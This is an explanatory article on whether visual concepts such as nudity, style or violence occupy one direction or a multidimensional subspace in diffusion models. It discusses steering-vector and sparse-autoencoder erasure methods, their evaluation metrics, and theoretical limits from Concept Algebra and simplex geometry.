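# Do visual concepts in diffusion models occupy a single direction or a multidimensional subspace?

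## What would it mean for a visual concept to be one direction?

Text-to-image diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, generate pictures from written prompts. Developers train them on very large collections of images from the web, so the models can produce content that deployers may want to block, such as nudity, a living artist's style, or a real person's face. Concept erasure, or concept unlearning, is the attempt to remove such content from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A concept here is something an image can show and a person can name.

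A trained model is a set of numbers with no list of concepts, so anyone who wants to erase a concept must first find it in those numbers. The simplest assumption is that the concept is a single direction, so that moving along it makes the concept stronger or weaker. Other assumptions are that the concept is a subspace spanned by several directions, a few separate clusters, or a direction that changes as the image forms.

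### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. *What the DAAM* (2022) lists the model's parts as a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. Given the prompt "a woman in a garden", the text encoder turns each word into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The program also fills a small grid, called the latent, with random noise. The latent is a compressed version of the image. The denoiser uses the latent, the word vectors and the current step number to predict the noise in the latent. The program subtracts some of that noise and runs the denoiser again on the result. Usually after a few dozen steps, the second half of the autoencoder expands the latent into pixels.

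The denoiser learns to do this from real images with known noise ε added. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖², where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, y is the encoded text and ε_θ is the predicted noise.

Text influences the image through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Each patch of the image forms a query Q, and two weight matrices, W_K and W_V, turn each word vector into a key K and a value V. The layer compares queries with keys and gives each patch a weighted average of the values, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of a key. A patch where a face is forming can draw mostly on "woman", and a background patch mostly on "garden". Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a related method, flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, meaning where the latent should move next (Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues,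 2026, *Steering Fields*).

### Four places to look

Researchers look for concepts in four places along this route. Text embeddings, the output of the text encoder, are the easiest to access, and for a given prompt they stay the same at every step. Internal activations are the vectors that the denoiser computes to make its prediction. They depend on the prompt, the layer, the step and the partly denoised image.

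The choice between text embeddings and cross-attention activations can matter a good deal. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, extracted a set of directions from each, using the same six prompts for a target concept. They then trained a simple classifier on each set and tested it on new, more varied prompts for the same concept. Averaged over artists' styles, cartoon characters and celebrities, the classifier built on activations recognised about five times as many prompts as the one built on text embeddings. A dimension count from the text embeddings therefore may not hold for the activations.

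The third place is the denoiser's output, the noise prediction. It equals the score multiplied by a negative factor that depends on the step. The score is the gradient that points toward images more probable under the prompt. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) treats concepts as subspaces of the score and edits an image by replacing only the part of the score that lies in one concept's subspace.

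The fourth place a concept can appear is the weights. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, so a concept can appear in them only as a weight change that strengthens or weakens it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a toy experiment on the concept "cat". Halving the cross-attention weights had a negligible effect on the cats the model drew, whereas rotating them slightly clearly altered what appeared. Evidently the direction of the weights matters more to the meaning than their length. But a rotation moves many directions at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether "cat" occupies one direction or many. Many erasure methods also store their edit in the weights, often as a LoRA, which is a weight change written as the product of two thin matrices.

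### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

A representation is the vector that a model computes at a given place in the network for a given input. Just as three numbers specify a point in a room, the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a real representation specify a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the geometry is the same.

A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, like "north" in the room. If a concept is a direction, the amount of the concept present is a single number, the distance travelled north. A subspace consists of all combinations of a few directions. North and east together span the floor, which has dimension two because it takes two numbers to locate a point on it. A manifold may be curved. If a hoop lies on the floor, one number, the angle, locates any point on it, but no straight arrow follows its curve, and the smallest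 flat subspace that contains it is the whole floor.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent concepts as directions. If this is true of a concept, adding the same vector in that direction to different representations should change their meaning in the same way.

In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak form is close to unfalsifiable, since finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linear representation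 to specify the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data. "Nudity is one direction" is incomplete by this standard because it leaves out the model, the place inside it and the images.

### Finding a direction and taking it out

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from contrastive prompt pairs, which match except that only one prompt names the concept. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) gives the pair "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". Researchers record the representations for both kinds of prompt, average each group and subtract one average from the other to get the vector.

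Suppose each representation has only three numbers, and two pairs yield:

| | With the concept | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 7, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (3, 5, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (6, 5, 3) | (3, 2, 3) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Average | (5, 6, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 4, 0) |

The steering vector is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so the unit direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). One way to weaken the concept in x = (4, 7, 1) is to subtract the steering vector, which gives (1, 3, 1), close to the partner without the concept, (1, 2, 1). The other is projection, x − (x·u)u. The dot product x·u multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results: 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 8. Subtracting 8u = (4.8, 6.4, 0) leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 1), which has no component along u. Projection removes more than subtraction here because the partner itself has a component of 2.2 along u.

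Gaintseva and colleagues use the dot product to estimate how much of the concept each image patch contains. They subtract β(x·u)u, where β sets the strength and β = 1 removes exactly the projection. In one variant, they leave patches with a negative dot product unchanged. "One direction" in this method means one direction per cross-attention layer and denoising step, because they compute a separate vector for each combination. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers, so a run of 50 steps would need 800 vectors.

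Averaging the vectors always gives one direction, even if the concept has several. To count them, researchers stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the direction along which the rows extend most, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on, with a singular value for each. The number of singular values above zero is the rank of the matrix. The square of a singular value, divided by the sum of all the squares, is that direction's share of the total. Researchers usually report this share as explained variance, though strictly the term applies only if they first subtracted the average row. For the two differences in the table, the rank is two, but the first direction accounts for almost 99% of the total, so most people would call it one direction with some noise.

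Real data always contain noise, so the rank comes out high and researchers have to choose a cut-off. Moon and colleagues keep directions until they cover 95% of the variance. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, uses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth to show how such a cut-off can mislead. The first two directions explain 74.9% and 18.8% of the variance. Based on the singular values Marchetti reports, a 90% cut-off would keep two directions and a 95% cut-off would keep three. But other methods suggest that the data lie along a closed loop, which is one-dimensional. SVD gives a higher number because it counts the straight directions needed to contain a shape, and a curved shape spans more directions than it has dimensions.

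### Steering, detecting and removing

People who call a concept "one direction" may mean that a single direction is enough to strengthen or weaken it, that a single direction is enough to detect it, or that deleting a single direction removes it. Papers often switch between these claims without distinguishing them.

Detection is the easiest to establish and shows the least about how the model works. A linear probe, a classifier that scores each representation by its dot product with one direction, can succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies the concept. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take in both images and text, warns that probes often find features with no causal role in the output. Even when a concept is a direction, the best direction for detecting it need not be the best for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the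 Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three language models while holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer than the best probing direction to the difference between the two classes' averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. This happens because variation among examples of the same class blurs a detector's score. A good detector tilts away from directions where that variation is large, which also moves it away from the difference between the averages.

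In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether 46 vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors, represent the change from two to three as the same direction across handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. They found a consistent direction within a single kind of picture in every case, but a direction carried over between kinds in only 46.9% of cases. Image generators may not behave the same way, but if they do, a steering vector computed from photographs might fail on drawings. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering can also fail in language models on a concept that the model clearly represents, when the encoding is nonlinear.

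Removal is the most demanding of the three claims. It requires that a detector can no longer find any trace of the concept and that the model can no longer generate any of it. One direction can be enough to turn a concept up and down but not to remove it. In the example above, projection takes the first pair to (−0.8, 0.6, 1) and (−0.32, 0.24, 1). The two groups now have the same average, but the members of the pair still differ.

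Steering harder along the same direction does not always help either. When *RASteer* (2026) raised the steering strength from 1.5 to 4, it got better at erasing styles and specific characters and objects, but not consistently better at removing unsafe content. Over the same range, recognition of the styles meant to be preserved fell from 99.0% to 93.3%. This kind of damage is a sign of entanglement, which means that the target's representation overlaps with those of content that should be preserved.

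### The measuring tools

The standard tool for measuring nudity is NudeNet, a detector that marks body parts in an image. The sample output on its PyPI page lists an exposed belly with a confidence of 0.80 and a box around it. Researchers choose which labels to count and how confident the detector must be. *SHIFT* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.6 and counts detections, so one image can add several to the total.

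The prompts usually come from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a test set introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which counted an image as nudity only if it showed exposed genitalia. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) instead counted every exposed body part in 4,703 I2P images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 809 detections, of which 424 were armpits, bellies and feet. A version edited with ESD, an erasure method that retrains the denoiser, produced 133, of which 86 were in those three categories. A "nudity" count may therefore consist largely of body parts that most people wouldn't consider nudity. The detector also tends to get gender wrong, which matters for any claim that a method works better on female than on male bodies.

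Two further scores track damage to harmless content. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in one shared space, and measures the cosine similarity between a picture and its prompt. Higher is better. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two whole sets of images. A vision network turns every image into a vector, and the formula compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

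FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, but scores are comparable only when they use the same reference set. Moon and colleagues compare generated images with real photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and unedited Stable Diffusion scores 13.20. In the tests by Facchiano and colleagues, unedited FLUX scores 0.00, so their reference is evidently FLUX's own output. The same tests show that the CLIP score can miss changes that FID detects. After an edit with UCE, a method that rewrites the cross-attention weights in one calculated step, the CLIP score stayed at 0.31 while FID rose to 38.31.

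FID can also miss the loss of styles that were not meant to be erased. When Moon and colleagues erased artists' styles with MACE, a method that uses LoRA, FID was 13.09, marginally better than for the untouched model, but the rate at which nine other styles appeared on request fell from 0.636 to 0.454. Captions of everyday scenes seldom mention a painter's style, so a model can lose several styles without any effect on the score.

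## Why do many methods treat a concept as one direction, and how well does that work?

A single direction is easy to use, and finding one takes only a few dozen prompt pairs and no retraining. One reason to expect the same direction to work across prompts is that much of a neural network consists of matrix multiplications, and for any matrix W, W(x + v) = Wx + Wv. Adding the same vector v to different representations x therefore shifts the result of the next multiplication by the same amount, Wv, whatever the prompt was. If that shift makes nudity less likely in one picture, it has a fair chance of doing so in another. It may not, because the network also contains nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention, where the same shift can have different effects.

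### Steering FLUX away from nudity

*SHIFT* applies this idea to FLUX.1, which has no separate cross-attention layers. The blocks that the method edits keep separate streams of vectors for text and image, which exchange information through joint attention. The researchers run the model on prompt pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", using the same random seed, and record the text stream as it leaves each block. They use 135 pairs for nudity and 20 for each concrete object. For each position in the text, they average the differences between the two prompts across all pairs and scale the result to length one.

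"One direction" here means one direction per text position per block. Unlike Gaintseva and colleagues, whose vectors vary with the denoising step, the researchers compute these directions at the first step and reuse them at all later steps. Recomputing them at every step worked no better.

During generation, the program subtracts αv from each text vector, where v is the direction for that position and block. A gate sets the strength:

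α = γ · η · c

The constant γ sets the overall strength. The factor c is the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the concept's, with negative values set to zero and high values capped. A prompt about a mountain lake should therefore get little or no push. The factor η comes from a linear classifier that estimates the probability p that the concept is present in the current activations. Apart from a cap, η is about 1/(1 − p) − 1, which is 0 when p = 0, 1 when p = 0.5 and 9 when p = 0.9.

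On the I2P prompts, unedited FLUX.1 schnell, a version distilled to run in four steps, produced 612 detections of exposed body parts. Steering cut this to 105, while the best competing method, which retrains the model, left 342. FID on everyday captions rose only slightly, from 31.63 to 31.91. Removing the gating factor c reduced detections further, to 85, with slightly worse image quality, so the gate is not essential for a single concept. Vectors computed on schnell also worked on FLUX.1 dev, a slower version of the model, where they cut detections from 605 to 156. Vectors computed on dev itself cut them only slightly more, to 152.

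The method worked much less well on small details. At the strongest setting tried, glasses still appeared in 52.2% of images, down from 93.2%, and hats in 47.8%, down from 90.0%. It also changed images it was supposed to leave alone. When the target was Snoopy, images of Mickey Mouse still matched their prompt almost as well as before, but their FID against the original Mickey images was 72.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, use a single vector for the whole network. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, they compute it in block 10 of 24, halfway through denoising, from pairs such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman". Adding it in blocks 3 to 10 at every step lowered a celebrity detector's score from 0.602 to 0.020. On FLUX, the same approach lowered the NudeNet score for nudity from 0.359 to 0.023. Using a separate vector for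 each block gave a celebrity score of 0.029 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Li and colleagues conclude from these similar results that the best directions agree closely across blocks, but two vectors can work equally well without pointing the same way.

One of their comparisons shows that a low detector score can be misleading. Vectors computed in early blocks lowered the celebrity score to 0.002, compared with 0.020 for the middle block, but they did so by distorting the whole picture.

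Li and colleagues always steer toward a chosen replacement. They have three vectors that remove Monet's style, one toward pixel art, another toward photorealism and a third toward monochrome. A contrastive vector always depends on the replacement as well as the concept being removed. These three vectors may share a component that leads away from Monet's style, but the method by itself doesn't isolate it.

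### A safety direction borrowed from a language model

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, computed a direction in a language model and used it to steer image generators. This tests whether the direction is an accident of one model's training, since such a direction should be of no use in another model.

They started from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in six categories, including sexual content, violence and hate. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a city sidewalk, and the unsafe prompt describes a bloodied corpse in the same place. They ran each prompt through a language model, such as Llama 3.1-8B, and averaged the last layer's vectors over all the words. The safety direction v_s is the mean difference between the averaged vectors of the safe and unsafe prompts.

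The direction from Llama can't be used as it is in an image generator's text encoder, because the two models use different coordinates. To translate it, Poppi and colleagues ran 27,000 harmless texts, mostly encyclopedia passages and image captions, through both models and tried three kinds of map from Llama's vectors to the encoder's. The strictest is essentially a rotation. If H_s and H_t hold the centred vectors of Llama and the text encoder as columns, SVD gives H_tH_sᵀ = UΣVᵀ, and the map is W = UVᵀ. The second, ridge regression, allows any linear map but penalises large weights. The third is a small neural network.

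They then rescaled the translated direction to suit the target model, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to every word vector that the text encoder passes on. The procedure uses no unsafe prompts on the image model's side.

The table gives the share of I2P prompts that led to an unsafe image, with FID in parentheses. An image counts as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it. Q16 is a classifier for violence and other disturbing content. The "native" direction comes from running unsafe and safe prompts through the image model's own text encoder.

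| | FLUX.1 schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.307 (29.2) | 0.384 (31.5) | 0.304 (31.7) |
| Random direction | 0.281 (31.8) | 0.222 (42.1) | 0.171 (45.8) |
| Native direction | 0.085 (35.3) | 0.163 (34.6) | 0.091 (42.1) |
| From Llama, rotation | 0.038 (34.4) | 0.087 (43.1) | 0.002 (73.5) |
| From Llama, ridge | 0.110 (35.5) | 0.171 (33.9) | 0.105 (42.2) |

On FLUX.1 schnell, the rotated direction from Llama cut the unsafe share from 30.7% to 3.8%, well below the share with the native direction. A direction from another language model, Mistral-7B, cut it to 3.3%. These results are good evidence that the difference between safe and unsafe text has a similar orientation in quite different models.

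Disturbance alone can cause part of such a drop. The random directions did little on FLUX, but they removed more than 40% of the unsafe images on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. The safety direction still has an effect of its own, since its ridge version left fewer unsafe images than the random direction on Qwen-Image and did less damage. The figure of 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo is less impressive because FID more than doubled.

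The neural network did about as well as ridge regression, which Poppi and colleagues take as a sign that the transferable part of safety is largely linear. But all three methods map one vector to another, so the comparison gives evidence about the relation between two models, and little about how many directions represent "unsafe" inside either of them.

When Poppi and colleagues took the direction from larger Llama and Mistral models, it suppressed less unsafe content and preserved images better. They suggest that larger models may spread safety over more directions, so the average captures less of it. With Qwen, model size made almost no difference.

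Another of their experiments is evidence against a single direction. They computed a separate vector for each of the six categories and tried three settings on FLUX.1 schnell. The first adds the global vector to every prompt, the second adds the plain average of the six vectors, and the third adds only the vectors that match each I2P prompt's category label. At a similar CLIP score, the label-based setting left the fewest unsafe images, followed by the plain average and then the global vector. Only the label-based setting uses several directions, since the plain average is itself one fixed vector, and its advantage over the global vector must come from how it weights the categories.

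However, the benchmark supplies the labels, and a deployed filter would have to guess them. "Unsafe" also covers several things that people name separately, so one direction is unlikely to serve them all equally well. To suppress all seven I2P categories at once, *SHIFT* adds up seven sets of directions, each with its own gate. This cut the share of inappropriate images from 40.6% to 14.0%. Neither result settles whether nudity alone needs more than one direction.

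### Vectors that work on both text and images

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that use the same weights to generate text and images. These models generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates words, so the results apply to diffusion models only by analogy.

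For each of eight concepts, they built 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of images edited in opposite ways. They computed a steering vector from each set and tested it on both text and images. A language model judged whether the steered output showed more of the concept than the unsteered one. In the table, 1 means that a vector from the other kind of data steers as well as the one made for that kind of output, and 0 means that it has no effect.

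| Concept | Text vector used on images | Image vector used on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (happy or sad) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour (red or blue) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth (near or far) | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos (peaceful or chaotic) | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness (clean or dirty) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age (young or old) | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size (small or large) | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Position (left or right) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

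The values above 1 arise partly because the vectors made from images did not steer images very well in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Steering position failed almost everywhere, usually even when the vector was applied to the same kind of output it was made from. A likely reason is that the method averages over all parts of the image and then adds the same vector to all of them. That suits a property of the whole scene, such as its mood, but works badly for "left", because the left side of the picture has to change differently from the right.

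In Emu3.5, each concept's text vector was nearly perpendicular to its image vector, except for colour. Yet on average the text vectors steered images at least as well as the image vectors did, so quite different directions can evidently strengthen the same concept.

A vector can also encode attributes that its pairs were not meant to define. In UniAR, Zeng and colleagues made a vector from English sentences and their French translations. Used on images, it produced mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, which is perhaps natural, but it also made people look more feminine. The vector entangled gender with French, even though the pairs seemed to differ only in language.

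### Does a single neuron suffice?

To compute a steering vector, a researcher has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder works from the activations alone. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation x from a few entries in a long list of features z:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of z is how far to move along it. Papers often call these features "neurons", but they are part of the autoencoder, not the image generator. If a concept is one direction, a good autoencoder might represent it with one feature.

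Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an autoencoder with 3,072 features on Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings. To remove nudity, they gave it a list of words such as "naked" and "topless" and subtracted half the contribution of every feature that became active, up to 32 per token (a word or part of one). The method therefore has no fixed number of features per concept and never isolates just one. The share of I2P images with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, while FID worsened from 16.71 to 18.67. The nudity test was easy because they had trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts themselves.

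Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, came closer to one feature per concept. They worked on activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention blocks, where the autoencoder turns 1,280 numbers into 20,480 features and keeps 32 active for each image patch. For every feature i they computed

score(i) = μ_i(with) / Σ_j μ_j(with) − μ_i(without) / Σ_j μ_j(without)

where μ_i is the feature's average activation on examples with or without the concept. A high score means that the feature takes a larger share of the total activity when the concept is there. Their cut-off selected one feature for each artistic style and, on average, 1.9 for each object. They repeat the selection at every denoising step, so the one feature for a style need not be the same from start to finish.

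Cywiński and Deja tested their erasure method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. After they blocked a style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of images and still recognised the other styles in 98.7%. For objects, the figures were 84.2% and 90.1%. Two details qualify the "one feature" result for styles. First, when the autoencoder had seen only half of the styles in training, erasure worked in 99.8% of cases for those styles and in 51.0% for the others, so how well one feature captures a style depends partly on the autoencoder's training data. Second, Cywiński and Deja multiply the feature by a negative number, which for cats and some other objects includes a factor of −30, instead of only switching it off. This pushes the activation in the opposite direction, so successful erasure doesn't show that the feature contained the whole concept.

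The strongest form of the claim appears in the title of a 2025 paper, *A Single Neuron Works*, cited in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026). Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) give evidence for a version of it in *SAEmnesia*. Ordinary autoencoders often split a concept over several features, so they train an existing autoencoder further with labels, rewarding strong responses from the feature assigned to each concept. For "flowers", the highest feature score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and one feature stood out clearly from the rest. They can then erase an object by steering one feature. SAEmnesia averaged 91.5% across the three UnlearnCanvas scores for objects, compared with 82.3% in their measurement of SAeUron. SalUn, a method that retrains selected weights, scored higher than both, at 94.3%.

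Cassano and colleagues use two features for nudity. The number comes from their labels, since they trained on two nudity prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman". Their method had nine nudity detections on I2P, compared with 18 for SAeUron.

Because they left the image generator unchanged, their results show that it has a direction along which a push removes most flowers or most bears. But this doesn't mean the generator stores flowers in one place, since the training rewarded the autoencoder for packing the concept into one feature. Similar concepts also still interfere with one another. After nine objects were removed in a row, accuracy on the content that should have stayed had fallen to 60.9%. By contrast, *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) introduces SAEParate, a method that leaves each concept spread over many features and trains the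 autoencoder to keep the patterns of different concepts apart.

### How one vector can move several directions

Successful steering shows that a change along a vector changes the image, which a successful detector does not show. If the vector also steers better than random vectors that damage the image equally, the effect is related to the concept. But steering can also succeed when the concept has several directions, because an average of several vectors has a component along each of them.

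Suppose a concept comes in two unrelated forms. Prompt pairs for the first form differ by (4, 0), and pairs for the second differ by (0, 4). Averaging equal numbers of each gives the steering vector (2, 2), whose unit direction is (0.71, 0.71). Both forms have a component of 2.83 along this direction, so subtracting it weakens both. To a researcher who only counts detections, one direction will seem to control the whole concept, although neither form points in that direction.

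To bring the first form from 4 down to 0, the program has to subtract (4, 4), which leaves (0, −4). This removes the form but also moves the representation four units along an unrelated axis. In general, if a concept has k perpendicular forms of equal length L, removing any one of them along the average direction takes a push of length L√k and leaves a stray displacement of L√(k − 1). That displacement is zero when there is one form and 2L when there are five. A harmless prompt at (0, 0) also moves, to (−4, −4), unless a gate prevents the push.

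A near-zero detection count is therefore about equally consistent with one direction and with several. Extra damage at high strength is weak evidence for several, but it could also come from entanglement with harmless content. The individual differences are more informative, because if the concept is one direction, nearly all of them should be parallel to their average, apart from noise. In the example with two forms, every difference is 45 degrees away from the average.

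## How many dimensions should a concept have in theory?

The number of directions a concept can occupy depends on how many alternatives it has, so we can derive a limit from theory without measurements. Wang and colleagues derived such a limit for diffusion models as part of Concept Algebra, their image-editing method.

### How Concept Algebra works

Concept Algebra edits the score, which for a noisy latent z and a prompt y is

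s(z | y) = ∇_z log p(z | y)

where p(z | y) is the probability of the latent under that prompt. A prompt seldom settles every concept. "A person" leaves the person's sex open, so Wang and colleagues treat a prompt as a set of probabilities over a concept's values.

They then assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the picture, which they call causal separability. One part of the image must depend only on the concept, another part only on the other content, and whatever is left on neither. The probability of the whole image is then a product with a separate factor for each part. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score is also a sum:

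s = s_concept + s_rest + s_0

Changing the concept changes only s_concept. To find the concept's subspace, a researcher takes a contrastive pair of prompts, such as "a man" and "a woman", and subtracts one prompt's score from the other's. The terms s_rest and s_0 are the same in both scores, so they cancel. With more prompts, the researcher subtracts one prompt's score from each of the others, and the differences span the subspace.

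If P is the matrix that projects onto this subspace, the edit is

s_edit = (I − P)·s(z | original prompt) + P·s(z | new prompt)

Suppose each score has three numbers and only the first represents style. The score for "a portrait of a mathematician" is (2, 5, 1), and the score for the new prompt, "Fauvism style", is (6, 0, 3). The edited score takes its first number from the new prompt and the other two from the original, which gives (6, 5, 1).

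The subspace depends on the latent, so the program recomputes it at every denoising step. "One-dimensional" here means one direction at a given latent, and the direction may differ at the next one.

Wang and colleagues tested Concept Algebra on 49 unlikely combinations of content and style, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten people compared the results with reference images. On average, they preferred Concept Algebra in 47.6% of cases, ordinary prompting in 16.2%, and a method that adds the style's score without projecting it in 16.4%. They judged all three bad in the remaining 19.8%. The projection evidently helps preserve the content, but the test did not include a version with only one style direction, so it doesn't show how many directions style needs.

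### Counting the alternatives

If sex has two values, "a person" describes a mixture of pictures of men and pictures of women. The score of a mixture is a weighted average of the separate scores:

s = w·s_male + (1 − w)·s_female = s_male + (1 − w)·(s_female − s_male)

The weight w depends on the latent, but the result always lies on the line through s_male and s_female, so two prompts are enough to span the concept and its dimension is one. Positions between the two ends also seem meaningful. When Wang and colleagues set the sex component to the average of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", the model generated androgynous figures.

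The same argument applies to any number k of alternatives. Because the weights in a mixture add up to one, the mixture equals one alternative, chosen as the reference, plus a weighted sum of the other k − 1 alternatives' differences from it. The dimension is therefore at most k − 1. Subtracting the mean instead gives the same limit, because the k centred vectors add up to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are linearly independent.

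There are hundreds of named art styles, so this rule alone would allow style to have hundreds of dimensions. Wang and colleagues expect far fewer, because they think of a style as a combination of simpler attributes such as colour, stroke and texture. If each attribute affects its own part of the image, the limit for style is the sum of the limits for its attributes. For example, five palettes, four kinds of stroke and three textures make 60 styles, but these would have at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 dimensions instead of 59.

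Style is still unlikely to be a single direction. An artist can change the palette and the stroke independently, and a single number can't record both changes separately. Wang and colleagues used 28 style names, from Art Deco to Dutch Golden Age, which allows at most 27 directions. They then used SVD to keep only enough directions to reach a chosen share of the variance.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proved that a concept with k alternatives needs all k − 1 dimensions if the alternatives exclude one another and the model can give them any set of probabilities. For example, if the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one line, no move along it could make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird". The three vectors must therefore form a triangle. Four alternatives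 form a tetrahedron, and the general shape is called a simplex.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) later found similar shapes in language models, where three related languages form roughly a triangle and four a tetrahedron, with more similar languages closer together.

However, such shapes are weak evidence about what a model has learned. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats Park and colleagues' analysis with categories of random, unrelated objects, and again with an untrained matrix of word vectors. Both also produced simplices. The language model in question, Gemma-2B, uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, and three random points in a space that large almost never lie on a line. We would therefore expect to find k − 1 dimensions for k alternatives by chance. A count well below k − 1 would be more informative, because it would mean that some alternatives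 share directions.

### Violence as an example

Suppose someone defines violence as bloodshed, gunfights and riots. By the counting rule, these three alternatives span at most two dimensions once their mean is subtracted, and those dimensions distinguish one kind of violence from another. Adding peaceful scenes as a fourth alternative raises the limit to three.

The kinds of violence can overlap, since a riot can include a gunfight, so it may be more natural to treat each kind as a separate yes-or-no attribute. Three attributes give eight combinations, but if the attributes are independent, the limit is still 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Adding torture and executions to the list raises the limit to five for the same model, so the limit depends on the definition of violence as well as the model.

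The simplest arrangement gives each kind its own axis:

| Scene | Representation | After projecting out (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Bloodshed | (3, 0, 0) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Gunfight | (0, 3, 0) | (−1, 2, −1) |
| Riot | (0, 0, 3) | (−1, −1, 2) |

A scene's component along the direction (1, 1, 1), scaled to length one, measures whether violence is present. It is 1.73 for all three violent scenes and 0 for the peaceful scene. The differences between the kinds of violence, such as (3, −3, 0), are perpendicular to this direction. In this example, violence therefore has one dimension for whether it is present and two for which kind it is.

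Much of the dispute over whether a concept has one direction or several arises because people are asking different questions. Both answers can be right about the same model, since one number is enough to say whether a picture is violent, but describing how violent pictures differ takes more than one.

Removing presence may not be enough for erasure. In the last column, the peaceful scene lies exactly at the centre of the three violent ones, so no linear probe can separate violence in general from peace. But each violent scene is still 2.45 away from the peaceful one, compared with 3 before, and a probe for riots alone would still detect them.

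Whether the model could still draw a riot depends on what its later layers respond to. If they produce violence only when the component along (1, 1, 1) is high, removing that direction is enough to prevent it. If they respond to the third coordinate, which has fallen only from 3 to 2, riots may just become less frequent or less intense. Researchers can't tell which is true from the arrangement of the points, so they have to change the model and look at the pictures.

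### Are presence and variety really separate?

Presence and variety need not be as neatly perpendicular in real models as they are in the table. Park and colleagues proved that they must be perpendicular if a pure presence vector exists, such as one that makes animals more likely without favouring mammals over birds. That vector has to be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird".

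They checked this in the last layer of Gemma-2B. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, although individual word pairs varied by more than that.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the importance of this result as well. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues apply a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that word vectors vary equally in all directions. In a high-dimensional space, this makes most vectors nearly perpendicular, regardless of what the words mean. The critique finds that even "joy" and "sadness", which one would expect to point in opposite directions, are nearly perpendicular.

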